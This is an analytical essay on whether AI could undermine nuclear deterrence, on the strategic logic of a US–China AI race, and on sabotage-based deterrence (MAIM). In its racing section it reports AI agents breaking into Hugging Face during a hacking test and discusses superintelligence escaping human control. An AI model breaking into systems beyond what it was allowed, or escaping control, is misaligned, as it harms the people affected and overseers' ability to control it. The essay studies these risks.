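Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs in 2025, discussed how AI might undermine that deterrence in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. Submarines are the hardest target. Radar barely penetrates seawater, sound bends and scatters in it, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might find them by combining faint clues, such as sonar echoes, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and wakes that satellite radar can detect. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine.

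An attacker would have to find every submarine at once, and the defender would try to prevent this. The defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in guarded waters near home. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

AI looks better suited to finding mobile missiles. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software. The software would only have to narrow down the area an attacker must bomb, not locate each launcher exactly.

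A truck-mounted missile launcher that drives at 60 km/h and was last seen ten minutes ago could be anywhere within 10 km of that sighting, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If one warhead can destroy a truck anywhere in 30 square kilometres, the attacker needs at least 11 warheads. If the truck can drive twice as fast, the area is four times as large and the attacker needs at least 42, so faster trucks are a cheap way to counter a sophisticated sensor. Roads and mountains would reduce both numbers by limiting where the truck can go.

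Decoys can also protect missile launchers. If a state hides 100 launchers among 400 fakes, an attacker who can't tell them apart and uses two warheads per target needs 1,000 warheads. Software that recognises 90% of the fakes cuts this to about 280, but if it also mistakes 3% of the real launchers for fakes, three survive. The attacker can make the software more cautious about labelling targets as fake, but must then bomb more fakes. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help the hider more than the finder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine".

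### Shields and command systems

AI could improve missile defence by predicting flight paths, designing lighter interceptors and telling warheads from decoys. But telling them apart requires reliable data on what a rival's decoys look like, and the rival controls most of that data. Winter-Levy points out that the rival could hide its decoys or stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data. It could also bypass missile defences by sending underwater drones into ports or smuggling small bombs into the country in advance. Ukraine attacked Russian bombers in June 2025 with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia.

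A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders is the hardest route to assess, because governments keep their weaknesses secret. The American network has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts. An attacker would have to get into a rival's comparable network, stay there undetected and disable enough of it at the right moment. The attacker couldn't rehearse on the real network, since a rival that noticed might think an attack had begun.

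Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help ensure a launch if its leaders were dead. Jamming is also temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival restored contact with them. States can reduce the danger by keeping critical systems off outside networks and having several independent ways to send orders.

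### Fearon's reply

James Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* that AI is unlikely to undo mutual vulnerability (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). A disarming strike needs thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work together the first time, and no one can test it at full scale, so even a brilliant AI would have little basis for estimating the strike's chance of success. It also couldn't predict which way an attack would come if a general chose by tossing a coin in private.

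Fearon complains that people in the debate can invent a new power for AI whenever someone names a countermeasure. If AI perfected missile defence, for example, a rival could smuggle bombs in instead, but someone can then suppose that AI would detect every smuggler. Fearon replies, "That would really be something." He adds that if AI could control the minds of foreign leaders, nuclear deterrence might not be among the five biggest problems.

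Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives a government very little to plan with. Fearon's argument is also strongest against an attacker who wants a guarantee that nothing will survive, because one who would accept some damage could combine several imperfect methods.

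If a rival has 300 warheads and a first strike destroys 90% of them, 30 remain. If a cyberattack then keeps half of those from launching and interceptors stop 80% of the rest, three land. But if the cyberattack fails and the interceptors stop only 20%, 24 land, and the attacker would learn which outcome it faced only after starting the war.

Whether three warheads would be acceptable is a political question. Most academic theorists of deterrence think that losing even a few cities would make any victory meaningless. American policy has long treated limiting damage as worthwhile, since losing two cities is far better than losing 20. A leader who already believes war is coming may well agree with that policy, so even a partial improvement in first-strike weapons matters.

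For now, the largest arsenals look safe, though smaller ones leave less room for error. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, even as American missile defences grow.

### What if weapons become ten times cheaper?

The best argument against Fearon is that AI could make a disarming strike affordable. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that such a strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. A leading state could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to watch the oceans, fleets of underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles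 could carry much smaller warheads, which would weaken the taboo against using them and, he estimates, reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands.

In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the cost-exchange ratio is 0.1. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the ratio rises to 10, and building more missiles becomes a losing strategy.

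Decoys could undo most of that gain. If the rival adds nine decoys at $10,000 each and the defender can't identify the real warhead, the defender needs an interceptor for each of the ten objects. It then spends $1 million against the rival's $1.09 million, and the ratio is back to about 1.

The tenfold saving is also doubtful. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration and sales another 21–22%. If AI made both of these free, production and launches would still take 31–51% of current spending, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale replies that much of the price of parts is for engineering and testing. For example, a device for finding a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000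 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He may be right about specialised parts made in small numbers, but a project with tens of thousands of interceptors already spreads its design costs over many units, so cheaper design would save less on each one.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that an attacker that struck without warning in peacetime would have to find only a handful of submarines, because most of a country's weapons sit in known silos, ports and garrisons. A state can avoid this by keeping more of its forces at sea and on the road, but that is expensive, and a rival may read a sudden dispersal as preparation for war.

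### Research that speeds itself up

The claim that superintelligence could put one state permanently ahead doesn't depend on any particular weapon. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how many months or years separate the leading projects. Several projects can keep pace if the transition takes decades, but if it takes weeks, a project that is a few months ahead may finish before any other has started.

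Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI could give the United States or China a decisive military advantage over the other. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thought a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years let the coalition crush a large Iraqi army. He also claimed that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib, in a commentary for LawAI, think he could be right but are unsure, because nuclear arsenals may be hard for AI to defeat.

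In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, in a line that the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival gets there alone, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains, and to use force to prevent it. (They call the resulting standoff MAIM.)

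All three arguments rely on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how this loop could make it practically impossible for other states to catch up while the growth continues.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. If the first generation takes 12 months, each generation doubles the speed of research, and improvements get no harder to find, then the second generation takes six months, the third takes three, and so on. A rival seven months behind is at most one generation behind for the first year and a half, but by month 23 the leader has finished four generations and the rival only one. If each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last,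 every generation takes 12 months and the rival is never more than one behind.

Public evidence shows AI helping with AI research, but it does not yet show a self-sustaining acceleration. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of one. But coding is only part of research, so faster coding speeds up the whole by less. If coding is half the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster, because people still do the other half at the old speed.

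People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave experienced programmers real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI helps now, but it is a good reason to distrust estimates based on developers' own impressions.

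### What is a seven-month lead worth?

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In late 2025 it estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the most advanced models. These estimates cover only models that companies have released, and they rely on general tests that may not reflect military usefulness.

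A seven-month lead is worth very little at the normal pace of weapons development. According to Pimpale, the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar network in 2028. The Pentagon's target for the second stage of Golden Dome is 2035. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI is likely to make all technology advance ten times faster if no one slows it down. Seven months would then be worth about six years of ordinary progress. That is a large lead, but well short of the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Matching the 1991 gap would take a much longer lead or much faster progress.

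A military also has to turn good ideas into working weapons. Fearon stresses that this means building factories, settling thousands of small decisions between people who disagree, and training forces. He expects the biggest military gains to go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, a change that depends on politics as much as technology. AI could shorten this work too, especially if it runs the factories. But satellites still have to reach orbit and interceptors have to pass tests, and a rival can watch much of this.

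Wealth alone doesn't overcome nuclear weapons either. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, but have had little success in forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea's leader can outbid much richer countries when his survival is at stake.

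AI could still give a state a serious but limited advantage. Better targeting could help a state seize or hold territory that its rival doesn't value enough to risk nuclear war over. It could, for instance, help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. This might be decisive in that war without letting China dictate terms to the United States.

Winter-Levy frames the problem as a race between AI progress and other states' ability to adapt. Sudden progress in software is the hardest case for rivals because they might not notice it. They would see an enormous network of underwater sensors during the years it took to build, but a sudden improvement in how the United States analyses data it already collects might leave no visible sign. China could keep driving its missile launchers along the same roads, unaware that the launchers had become easy to find.

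### Why AI is harder to judge than missiles

In 1961 satellite photographs showed American officials that the missile gap did not exist. Photographs could not settle the same question about AI, because they can show how many data centres a rival has but not how capable the models inside are or what they are doing. Tests of AI are often inaccurate, so two governments can look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is ahead. This uncertainty can hide a real threat or make a government see one that does not exist. It also makes reassuring a rival as difficult as it is with secret weapons programmes.

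AI models are also easy to copy. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, so military capability could spread through a country's armed forces faster than a new missile would. But a rival can also steal the model, so it should be less afraid of falling permanently behind, although a stolen model is of limited use without the chips to run it. Karl Mueller, in the same RAND collection as Fearon, suggests that China might be content to let American companies develop the technology first, then copy what they learn and use it more effectively. In that case, attacking the American programme would be counterproductive for China.

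Private companies own the leading American AI models, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists this among the main differences between the two technologies. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use a powerful AI owned by an American company, and so fear it less. But if Washington can't control the company, it also can't credibly promise that the company will hold back. Public sales let rivals learn roughly what a company's models can do, but not what a stronger model used only internally can do.

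Finally, AI may progress suddenly. Nuclear arsenals took decades to grow, and each side could see new silos and submarines before they were ready. If AI could improve greatly within months, a rival would have little time to build countermeasures or negotiate. As the earlier examples of preventive war showed, a balance that shifts quickly is much harder to bargain over than one that shifts slowly. A government that expects a sudden jump might therefore act on weak evidence, fearing that it would be too late to respond if it waited for more.

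### When belief is enough

Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as certain. Most presidents would probably have doubts, which would help to prevent an attack. But those doubts would do little to reassure China, whose leaders might respond to even a small chance that the president would believe the system.

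In *AI and the Bomb* (2023), James Johnson is more worried than Fearon about this kind of reaction. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, summarises his argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that keeps crises under control. An officer can ask a colleague why they recommend raising the alert level, but may not be able to find out why a machine recommends it. Fearon mostly asks whether AI could make a first strike succeed, while the danger Johnson describes exists even if it couldn't. Their views still overlap, because Fearon also thinks mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned first strike.

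A state that fears for its nuclear forces may prepare to fire them sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that nuclear powers could move towards hair-trigger alert and treat increasingly ambiguous signals as signs of an attack. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a retelling of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's essay, raises the possibility that a state might also let lower-ranking officers launch, or remove steps from its launch procedure. Russia might eventually also be able to launch its nuclear-powered cruise missile early in a crisis and keep it in the air. The United States could mistake this for the start of an attack, even if Russia meant it as a warning.

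These measures can easily be worse than the threat. Suppose the chance of a disarming attack is 0.1% a year, and a policy of launching on warning would eliminate that risk but add a 0.5% yearly chance of launching by mistake. The policy would make nuclear war five times as likely. No government knows either number, and one that has just heard about a breakthrough in a rival's AI will probably overestimate the chance of an attack.

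Horowitz (2026) expects that the more confident nuclear states are that they can retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. If so, protecting submarines, launchers and communications is useful even if AI never threatens them, because it gives leaders less reason to rush. Unfortunately, a frightened government can change its launch orders in a day, years before it could finish building a new submarine.

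## Does racing to match a rival's AI make a state safer?

A state that fears a rival's AI can try to build one that is as good, preferably before the rival does. A lead would deny the rival any chance of dominance. Even a tie would help, because the rival can't use its AI to dictate terms if it is no better than anyone else's.

A lead might also make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety, as Rendall and colleagues explain. A country seven months ahead, for example, could stop for six months to test its system and still finish first. He hoped the United States would then use its strong position to set up international safety rules. Other supporters of racing doubt that anyone could enforce such rules and see no alternative to winning. One of them wrote, "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you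 lose," a view that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disagrees with.

### Are the United States and China racing?

American officials describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The new programme would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and played down calls to slow AI development.

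The government's actions fit this talk less well. Katzke and Futerman (2025) noted in *The Manhattan Trap* that the Commission's proposal had not yet had much effect on policy, and that most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China rather than a crash programme for superintelligence. Since then the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on AI chips, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. The government would be unlikely to allow these sales if it expected the next few years to decide who dominates the world.

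There is even less evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little in its public statements or behaviour to suggest this. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States had constructed this story almost entirely by themselves. Some of them probably believe it, but technology companies also use it in lobbying. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) write in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about having the most advanced model.

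On the other side, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan in 2025 to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan is not national policy. But the lack of public statements is also weak evidence, because a government that wanted to develop superintelligence first might not announce it.

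If China isn't racing, the United States risks repeating the error of the missile gap, when it built a thousand missiles partly in response to a Soviet force that barely existed. Rendall and colleagues worry that an American sprint would persuade China to start racing.

### Why matching may not deter

A state that matches its rival's nuclear missiles can destroy the rival's cities in return, but matching its rival's AI doesn't by itself give it any comparable ability. The state has to use the AI to make weapons or to protect its existing nuclear forces. Protecting those forces requires AI good enough to keep them hidden, which is a lower standard than having the best AI in the world.

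A state is also most likely to succeed in matching a rival's AI when it least needs to. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could be decisive only if it greatly increased military capability in a short time, since rivals could otherwise keep up or interfere. But if that happened, a state a few months behind might have no time to catch up.

Matching could also add to the danger. People could lose control of an advanced AI, so that it acts in ways its makers did not intend and can no longer stop. Today's systems already break rules in pursuit of their goals. Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. A superintelligence that escaped control might harm every country, including those that had no part in building it.

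Suppose each superpower builds a superintelligence, and each system has a 10% chance of escaping control. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. It would be closer to 10% if both countries used similar methods and shared the same faults, but higher if racing made them careless. Nuclear arsenals can cause accidents too, but a state that doubles its missiles doesn't usually create a new chance of destroying itself and everyone else.

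### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that two governments racing to build AI might not slow down even if a mistake could destroy them both. The paper explains why by comparing an AI race with a nuclear standoff.

In the nuclear case, let V be the value of a successful first strike and p the chance that it succeeds. Let I be the cost of attacking and D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Attacking is worth pV − (1 − p)D − I on average. Waiting preserves the peace, which counts as zero. So a strike pays only if V is greater than

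V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

If p is 0.5 and I is 1, raising D from 10 to 100 raises V* from 12 to 102. When retaliation would do more damage, a state would have to gain more before it attacked.

In the AI race, V is the value of controlling the first AGI, I the cost of deploying it, p the chance that it is safe and D the damage to each country if it isn't. The state that deploys first can again expect pV − (1 − p)D − I. But Tan assumes that if a state waits, its rival deploys instead. The waiting state then gets nothing if the AI is safe, because the winner takes all, and suffers the same damage if it isn't, so waiting is worth −(1 − p)D. The damage term is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so deploying is better whenever V exceeds I/p. With the numbers above, the threshold is 2, whether D is 10 or 10 million.

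Suppose V is 5 and D is 10. Deploying is worth 2.5 − 5 − 1 = −3.5, and waiting is worth −5. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, yet each rushes to deploy. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 2 to 12 in this example and widens as D grows. He concludes that even a serious AI accident would probably not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

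### Testing Tan's assumptions

The payoff from acting first has the same formula in the nuclear standoff and the AI race. The two cases differ only in what a state expects if it waits, which is peace in the standoff and an equally dangerous rival AI in the race.

A small change in that expectation can change the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival will hold back if the state does. The threshold becomes (I + 0.1 × (1 − p)D)/p, which is 3 if D is 10 and 12 if D is 100. So if the catastrophe is bad enough, even a small chance that the rival will wait can make waiting worthwhile.

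The damage D also matters if waiting makes the rival's AI safer. In Tan's model, AI can become safer with more research, but his comparison assumes that the state that waits faces the same risk as the one that deploys. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy a year later, and that its AI would then have a 60% chance of being safe rather than 50%. The threshold for deploying now is then 4 if D is 10 and 22 if D is 100.

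However, a state may believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, the threshold falls to zero when D is 10. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with D. A government that greatly fears AI but trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has the strongest reason to hurry. Both governments can easily believe that their own engineers are the ones to trust.

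The winner-takes-all assumption matters less for the cancellation, because D cancels out even if the loser gets a share of the prize. But sharing reduces the incentive to rush. If the loser gets a quarter, the threshold rises from 2 to 4, and if it gets half, neither state gains by being first. Tan suggests agreeing in advance to share the benefits. With D at 10, the loser would need about 45% of the prize for both states to wait as long as is best for them jointly. But such an agreement faces the commitment problem, because a winner with a decisive advantage could keep everything.

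A state that lost the race but still had a working nuclear deterrent wouldn't have to rely on the winner's promise, so Tan's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing looks too strong for the largest nuclear powers.

### When restraint can hold

Abraham and colleagues, writing for RAND, start before the race has begun. Each of two countries chooses whether to develop AGI carefully or quickly. Whoever gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If only one of them hurries, the careful country still has a chance x of finishing first. If either hurries, both suffer a cost c from the extra danger. Restraint by both is stable if

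c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains, on average, by hurrying while its rival is careful. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, this gain is 2.4. If c is 1, each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 4, a country whose rival is careful gets 6 by being careful too and only 4.4 by hurrying, so neither has a reason to hurry first.

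But if the rival is already hurrying, both countries suffer c whether or not the other country hurries too. So c cancels out, as D does in Tan's model, and the other country is better off hurrying as well. The two models therefore largely agree about what happens once a race is under way. They differ in that Tan takes it as given that the rival is racing, while Abraham and colleagues treat racing as a choice the rival might not make.

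They also consider a version in which countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, restraint breaks down even with c at 4 when hurrying earns more than about 0.08 extra per round. If the chance is 50%, the threshold is 1.6. Commercial profits can outweigh fear of an accident while AGI seems distant, but fear matters more as AGI gets closer. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly concludes that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

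Roussel and colleagues go further and find that a state might pause even if its rival doesn't. They assume that an AI built in a race has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and that one built after a pause has none. They set the value of winning safely at 1, losing safely at 0, and a catastrophe at −C.

For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas imply that each prefers to pause as long as the other does if C is above about 1.6, and prefers to pause regardless if C is above about 8.9. A state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to about 18%, but it also reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, because it may still finish first with a safe system. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that small reduction is worth the lower chance of winning. In Tan's model, pausing alone has no such benefit, because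 a state that waits always loses and does nothing to reduce the risk.

| Model | What a state expects if it holds back | What a worse catastrophe does |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear standoff | Peace | Deters a first strike |
| Tan | The rival deploys an equally dangerous AI | Nothing |
| Abraham and colleagues | The rival may hold back too | Makes restraint stable if both choose it |
| Roussel and colleagues | It may still finish first, with a safe AI | Makes a joint pause stable, and eventually a pause by one state alone |

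The two more hopeful models make careful development look safer than it probably is. Abraham and colleagues assume no extra danger if both countries are careful, and Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all risk. If careful development also had a 10% chance of catastrophe, pausing would achieve much less. The models also leave out the possibility that the loser of the race attacks.

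### Other ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race has three main dangers: a country may lose it, it may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI. The first is easy to forget. At most one country can win, and the United States could race and still lose.

Katzke and Futerman try to show that the case for racing defeats itself. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But then China would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States succeeded. They see only three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of war:

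- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. In that case they aren't racing, and there is no need to beat them.
- It keeps the project secret. This is unlikely to work, because such a project needs enormous amounts of electricity, chips and staff.
- Its rivals think they can win. Then the race is close, and nobody has a lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal the American system, the United States is paying to speed up its rival's programme. If China can't steal it, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

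A race could also cause a war indirectly. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so Rendall and colleagues expect racing to raise the chance that a crisis there turns into a war. Kreps and colleagues debate whether the main danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI arrives. If the main danger is that period, faster development might help by shortening it. But faster development would also leave less time to negotiate, and as Bas and Coe found for nuclear programmes, the danger is greatest just before the weapon is ready.

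Racing makes losing control of AI more likely because it leaves less time for safety research, takes people and money away from it, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage, and that safety methods that work on one system may then fail on a far more capable one a few months later.

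Winning the race might harm a country even if it kept control of its AI. An AI that could defeat any foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it great power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, which is a problem for Americans who want to race to protect democracy.

This argument is strong against anyone who claims that superintelligence will be decisive and that the United States can safely get there first. It is much weaker against someone who expects AI to give a useful but limited advantage. A limited advantage would give the United States less reason to race, but it would also give China less reason to start a war over AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

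### What if the rival is less careful?

Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. How much trust a country needs depends on the payoffs. Suppose holding back together is worth 10 to each country, racing each other 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. In the RAND example with c at 4, it would need to be more than 60% sure. A government that thinks the chance is 30% would therefore hold back in the first case but race in the RAND example.

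The best argument for racing is that restraint may let someone more reckless take the lead. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it should race.

These numbers leave out the risk that racing leads to war. If that risk is 15%, and war would be as bad as the other outcomes, the total risk of racing is about 24%. The numbers also leave out the effect of American restraint on China. If China is mainly reacting to the United States, restraint might reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to, say, 5%. Whether the United States should race therefore depends heavily on China's intentions, about which there is little good evidence.

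Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which pausing makes the leader more likely to be overtaken. Suppose one country has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. With their other assumptions unchanged, it prefers to pause alone once C is above about 1.4. But the country behind keeps racing until C is about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between those values, the leader pauses while its rival races.

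This supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a large lead, but only if the leader would use it to reduce the risk of an AI escaping control. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. A leader that thinks its rival is close behind may also keep putting off the pause.

A country can also share safety methods with its rival without giving up its lead. Rendall and colleagues suggest this because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing works best for methods that make an AI safer without making it more powerful, though the two effects may be hard to separate.

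Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare for advanced AI by making its AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that did this well could tolerate coming second in a race between ordinary military rivals, but it would have little protection if the winner lost control of its AI.

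## Could sabotage, or the threat of it, hold back a rival's AI?

A state that doesn't want to race but doesn't trust its rival to hold back could try to stop the rival's project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this option in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. They expected the United States and China to deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

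The idea of using force against AI projects predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international ban on building more advanced AI. He wanted the countries that joined to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban (MIRI, *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Under MAIM, by contrast, rivals would threaten each other even without a treaty.

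### What MAIM would deter

MAIM is mainly meant to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that other states would have two reasons to stop one. If it worked, the state running it might come to dominate them. If that state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, so even its allies might object.

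A state making this threat would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measure gives the rival a chance to back down.

The proposal also includes steps to keep the standoff stable. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would let each other inspect data centres, and they would avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

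Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as both. They expect states to be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone proposes, and they recommend rules to make the sabotage less chaotic. So a critic has to show that the rules would make the standoff worse, or that something else would work better, and not just that the standoff would be dangerous.

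### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate against the attacker's whole society, whereas under MAIM a state acts before the event it fears and mainly targets the rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Past attacks on nuclear programmes, which mostly caused delays, are therefore a better guide to MAIM than nuclear deterrence is.

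In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. He says peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. An attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to trace. The victim's weapons would survive it and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

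Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of the features don't matter here. A state that sabotages a project isn't retaliating, so it doesn't need a force that can survive an attack. Sabotage can also deter even if no one can prove who did it, because the project fails anyway. That is right, but a victim that can't tell who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country.

### Is losing the project enough of a threat?

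Sabotage is a form of deterrence by denial, since the targeted state loses mainly what it was trying to build. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller objected that a state that gives up its project loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged, so a threatened state may as well try to complete the project.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage would stop the project 80% of the time, the state still gains 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average by trying. Sabotage deters the state only if it works more than 90% of the time.

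A threat of punishment lowers that figure. If the rival would also inflict damage worth 50 on other things the state values, whether or not the sabotage works, a success rate above 40% is enough. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on threats like this, which are much more likely to lead to a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer, which is to threaten only the most dangerous kind of research. Suppose the state could instead develop AI more slowly, with people in charge, and its rival would leave that project alone. If the slower project is worth 30 after costs, the recursion is worth trying only if it offers more than that. Sabotage then has to work only about 60% of the time to deter the state. The RAND objection is strong against a threat to stop all advanced AI but much weaker against a threat to stop one way of building it.

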